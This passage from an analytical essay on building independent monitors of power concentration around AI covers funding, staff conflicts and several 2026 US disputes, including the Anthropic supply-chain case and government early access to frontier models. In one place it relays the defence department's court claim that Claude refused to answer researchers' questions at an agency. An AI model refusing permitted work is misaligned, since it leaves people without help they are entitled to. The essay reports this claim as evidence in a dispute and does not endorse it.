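A university could collect the evidence, a panel of judges and engineers could decide whether it meets a threshold, and a legislature or court could respond. Dividing the work this way makes it harder to act on a false accusation, but easier to block a true warning. Suppose each body independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. Official action on an invented threat would require all three to be compromised, which has a 0.1 per cent chance. Blocking a true warning would require only one, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 per cent.

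If three hosts collect evidence separately and each can publish alone, someone would have to control all three to suppress a warning, but any one of them could issue a false one. A sensible design therefore has several hosts collecting evidence and a separate panel judging their findings. The panel shouldn't be able to stop the hosts from publishing, or someone could suppress a warning by controlling the panel alone.

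Famine monitoring shows how a second host can help. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Sudan's government stopped cooperating with the UN-led hunger classification in 2024. NPR reports that American officials used FEWS NET's reports that year to choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains. FEWS NET itself went offline the following year. Separate hosts are less useful if they share a funder or a data source, so a monitor with offices in Washington and Gothenburg should have different donors for each and keep complete copies of the data at both.

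An endowment could replace annual grants. If it spent 4 per cent of its capital each year, it would need $50 million to fund a team costing $2 million a year. That is far more than Longview Philanthropy's typical grants. A cheaper alternative is a reserve of three years' costs, or $6 million, which donors top up annually. If they withdrew, the team would have three years to find others. The endowment shouldn't hold shares in AI companies, because a finding that hurt a developer would then reduce the monitor's own income. An endowment also wouldn't restore access that a government had withdrawn.

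For confidential records, an auditor could inspect the evidence and publish only a finding. After reading an agency's order log, for example, the auditor might report only that fewer than two outside officials now approve each order. The public could not check this finding, so two auditors appointed by different bodies should examine the same log and publish any disagreement. They should also be free to report that an agency refused to cooperate, which outsiders can understand without seeing secret documents.

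The proposed FRONTIER Act would make frontier developers submit to review by "independent verification organizations" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Their independence would depend largely on who chose and paid them. Oversight of the government might change sooner, because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Lawmakers have promised investigations of surveillance, government technology and the White House's ties to the industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An opposition majority has a strong incentive to investigate, but it may lose interest when its own party holds the presidency, so a permanent auditor would be more even-handed than a series of hearings.

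### Who watches the host

A host's staff are often the first to see it go wrong, but their warnings help only if someone listens. Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, publicly questioned the bank's Doing Business report in January 2018 and resigned twelve days after his first accusations. According to the Center for Global Development, the issue then faded until another whistleblower came forward in 2020. A monitor should let its staff take complaints to an outside body that can publish them, so that managers can't suppress complaints about themselves.

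It should also make late changes visible. The index team had approved China's rank of 85 before anyone altered the data. If the team had then deposited a hash of the approved data with an outsider, anyone could later have discovered that the published version was different. Brett Matsumoto, the new labour statistics commissioner, has promised that career staff must approve any change of method and that the bureau will announce it beforehand with supporting research.

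A monitor's donors need scrutiny because many people with the money and interest to fund one also have stakes in AI. Stanford's AI Index has listed Google and OpenAI among its supporters, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has helped lead its steering committee. Epoch AI has received much of its funding from the philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic. OpenAI also paid Epoch AI to build a mathematics test, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems about this arrangement. None of this shows that either organisation distorted its figures, but a developer that compared poorly with Anthropic or OpenAI could easily cite these ties to attack the figures.

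A monitor could refuse money from any company it tracked, publish every donation and cap each donor's share of its budget at a fifth. It would then need at least five donors, and losing one would not force it to close. Donors should not influence thresholds or see findings before the public does.

Rules for staff are more difficult, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Banning all of them would leave the monitor with less expertise. The bill to revive the technology office would allow experts from industry to join for up to a year, with measures to limit conflicts of interest. A stricter rule for a power monitor could require staff to sell their shares in AI companies and bar them for two years from cases involving a former employer. The rule would also have to cover future jobs, since an analyst who hoped to work for a developer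 might hesitate to criticise it.

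## Ambiguous events of 2026 as tests of a monitor

Even a monitor with good staff and a secure budget would have to interpret events with more than one plausible explanation. Four events in the United States in 2026 show how difficult this can be. No monitor of this kind existed at the time, so the readings and responses suggested here are illustrations, and hindsight makes them look easier than they would have been.

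### Limits on military and surveillance use

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. That September it insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a court petition by Anthropic (*Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

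Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the later dates from a court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and the company refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label officials had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March.

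The department argued that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating operations (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026)). It also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic thought the two uses it had barred were unsafe.

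A useful indicator is the number of parties outside the chain of command who can refuse a use of military AI. The new contract term would have lowered that number by one, much as the imaginary surveillance decree did by removing the justice ministry lawyer. A reasonable innocent explanation is that the department didn't want an unelected software company to have the power to veto military operations. The worrying explanation is that the department was removing a limit on domestic surveillance and punishing the company that had insisted on that limit, so that other suppliers wouldn't try the same.

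Two courts have examined the dispute. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply risk in unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but thought the department's behaviour didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called the company a risk.

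On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that motive was irrelevant under the law (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The rulings don't directly conflict. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California case depended on a statute about risks from an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court also found that the exclusion was a response to the refused contract term, not to Anthropic's advocacy.

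The case remains open. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

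In early March a monitor could have known about the disputed term, the refusal and the penalty. It probably couldn't have seen the internal memo that Lin later cited, in which officials gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level. But a legislative committee could have sent the department a letter with two questions:

- Who decides whether a particular surveillance or weapons use is lawful, and can anyone outside the department overrule them?
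- Why would ending the contract not have been enough?

If the department had named a judge or an independent inspector in its first answer, the loss of Anthropic's veto would have mattered much less. The second question is about punishment, and the courts have disagreed on it. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*), while the appeals court accepted that no milder measure would have dealt with the risk.

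The monitor could also have recorded that Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation. Both courts later found the procedure flawed, although the appeals court considered the error harmless.

### Early access for the government

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It creates a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government would also help choose those partners. The stated aim is to protect public and private computer systems from attack, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

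Because the order was public, a monitor could have recorded on the same day that the executive branch might gain up to a month of privileged access to each model. It could also have recorded that the order lacks safeguards, with no expiry date for the scheme, no role for Congress, and no right that a developer could enforce in court.

A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so there is a good case for letting defenders use it first. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the scheme's secrecy but agrees that security review before release is reasonable in principle. The worrying interpretation is that the scheme gives officials capabilities that legislators, judges and political opponents lack. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing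 System* (2026) that the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and deny it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. De Mooy reports that the controls shut the models down for 19 days. The Center for American Progress considers the controls a threat to every other developer and therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It accepts, however, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

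Officials finished the framework in early August but showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Gizmodo relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials also told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order.

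Secrecy about test methods is easy to justify because attackers could learn from them, but secrecy about the rules on who gets access is harder to justify. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have for decades included public technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

A cheap test already exists. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit that De Mooy advises, suggests asking:

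- what makes a model covered;
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out;
- who decides who gets access, and by what criteria;
- what a developer can do about a decision it thinks is wrong;
- what the public will be told, and when.

Officials could answer all five questions without revealing how to attack a computer. A monitor should also ask what they did with each model during the 30 days. A log checked by an independent inspector would support the stated purpose if it showed only security testing, but not if it included research on domestic political groups. Several senators have already asked the administration for information about the framework, so this first step needs no new institution.

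### Cyber capabilities for selected users

AI companies also restrict access themselves. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Particle News, an aggregator, puts the number of partners at about 40 to 50. It also relays Anthropic's claims that Mythos found thousands of software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, and produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser in testing.

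If those claims are even roughly right, releasing the model to everyone at once would have been reckless. The restriction was a safety measure, but it also gave a few dozen organisations a powerful tool that their rivals and critics couldn't use. A monitor that tracked only the number of users would have shown the same reading whether Anthropic wanted to protect the public, gain an advantage or both.

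Accounts of OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June differ on how much say the government had over who got the model. OpenAI stated that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that their participation had been "shared with the government". RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, describes the partners as entities "vetted by the federal government", and the trade publication PYMNTS reports that the administration approved them. The difference matters because officials could have kept the model from an organisation they disliked if they approved each partner, whereas the company made the choice if it only informed them.

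OpenAI also said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. The restriction lasted about two weeks, which fits the innocent explanation that it was a short security check. But it ended after the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light, which also fits the worrying explanation that companies now need the president's permission to release a model.

A monitor could have asked each company who had the final say over its partners, how many applicants it had turned away and why, and when it would review the restriction. It could also have asked whether any partner answered to a legislature, a court or a state government run by the opposition. Rejected organisations could have checked some of the answers. Companies wouldn't have to name their partners, because the number of each type would be enough.

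### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the White House accord with AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with the defence department's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to the announcement, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members.

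The stated aims are to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton said not being first would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. It will also review how agencies learn about hacks and other incidents and suggest better responses under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

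Better coordination makes sense, because many agencies deal with AI and several companies' systems had recently broken into outside computers. But the group brings together officials who run intelligence agencies, investigate companies and buy military technology, under the direct supervision of the president's office. The worry is that they could more easily put joint pressure on a developer that refused a request. The announcement gave them no new legal powers, so the change would have shown up in a chart of reporting lines but not in an indicator based on legal powers.

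The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November as its main contact with the group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes an October memo under which prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. This could keep two offices from duplicating a case, but it could also let political appointees protect a favoured company or pursue an unpopular one. The memo alone is not enough to tell which will happen.

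The announcement also led to a false alarm. A widely shared post claimed that the Justice Department had practically admitted to using "Super Intelligence and Quantum Computing" to examine the November election. The White Rabbit Report (2026), a small newsletter, checked the memo for its article *The Task Force Is Real* and found nothing about ballots, voter rolls or quantum computing. A monitor that required a supporting document before raising an alarm would have avoided this mistake.

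The White Rabbit Report also relays Politico's account of the group's charter, which covers civil liberties and allows an extension beyond 120 days. A monitor could ask the White House to publish the charter, a full list of members and a log of their meetings with AI companies. It could also ask whether the task force tells the group about open investigations, and whether leaders of both parties in Congress will receive the report. The deadline had not arrived as of early December, so it was too early to judge the group by its recommendations.

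### Telling a safety measure from a concentration of access

Simple probability shows why the access indicator fails. To update a suspicion, an analyst multiplies the odds by how much more likely a new fact is under one explanation than under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(fact if concentrating power) ÷ P(fact if acting for safety)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a group is seeking power. If 90 per cent of power-seekers and 90 per cent of cautious developers would restrict access to a dangerous model, the likelihood ratio is 1, so learning that the group has restricted access leaves the suspicion at 10 per cent.

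Four other facts are more informative:

- **Outside oversight:** someone who doesn't answer to the people with access can inspect how they use it.
- **Expiry:** the restriction ends on a set date unless someone renews it and gives reasons.
- **Equal access:** the legislature and the courts can use the same capabilities, or at least observe their use.
- **Right of appeal:** an excluded organisation can take its case to someone who didn't make the original decision.

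Suppose each of these four safeguards is missing in 60 per cent of the cases in which someone is concentrating power, and in 30 per cent of the innocent ones. Each missing safeguard would then double the odds that someone is concentrating power. If the probability started at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), it would rise to 64 per cent (odds of 16 to 9) if all four were missing, and fall to about 1 per cent if all four were present. These numbers are invented, and the calculation exaggerates the effect by treating the safeguards as independent. Officials in a hurry might omit all four for that one innocent reason.

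The table applies the four facts to the events. "Unclear" means that the public record doesn't settle the point.

| Added fact | Exclusion of Claude | Early government access | Companies' cyber limits | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside oversight | Two federal courts | None required by the order | Unclear | Reports only to the president's office |
| Expiry | Unclear | 30 days for each model, none for the scheme | Two weeks for GPT-5.6, unclear for Mythos | Report due after 120 days, extension possible |
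| Equal access | Unclear for the systems replacing Claude | Not guaranteed | Unclear | Unclear whether Congress will get the report |
| Right of appeal | Yes, but only after the penalty | None created by the order | Unclear | Depends on which powers members use |

The many unclear entries are a reason to ask for information, but they are not evidence of a plot. A letter requesting information imposes so little burden that the cost rule would justify one in all four cases, even at a suspicion of 10 per cent. The public record would not justify steps near the top of the response ladder, such as suspending a system, because each event has a plausible innocent explanation that nobody has ruled out.

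Safeguards such as expiry dates and independent inspectors are also valuable when everyone's motives are good. An honest official with exclusive access can lose the next election or be dismissed, and a less honest successor would inherit that access. A monitor can therefore recommend these safeguards without first proving what anyone intends.
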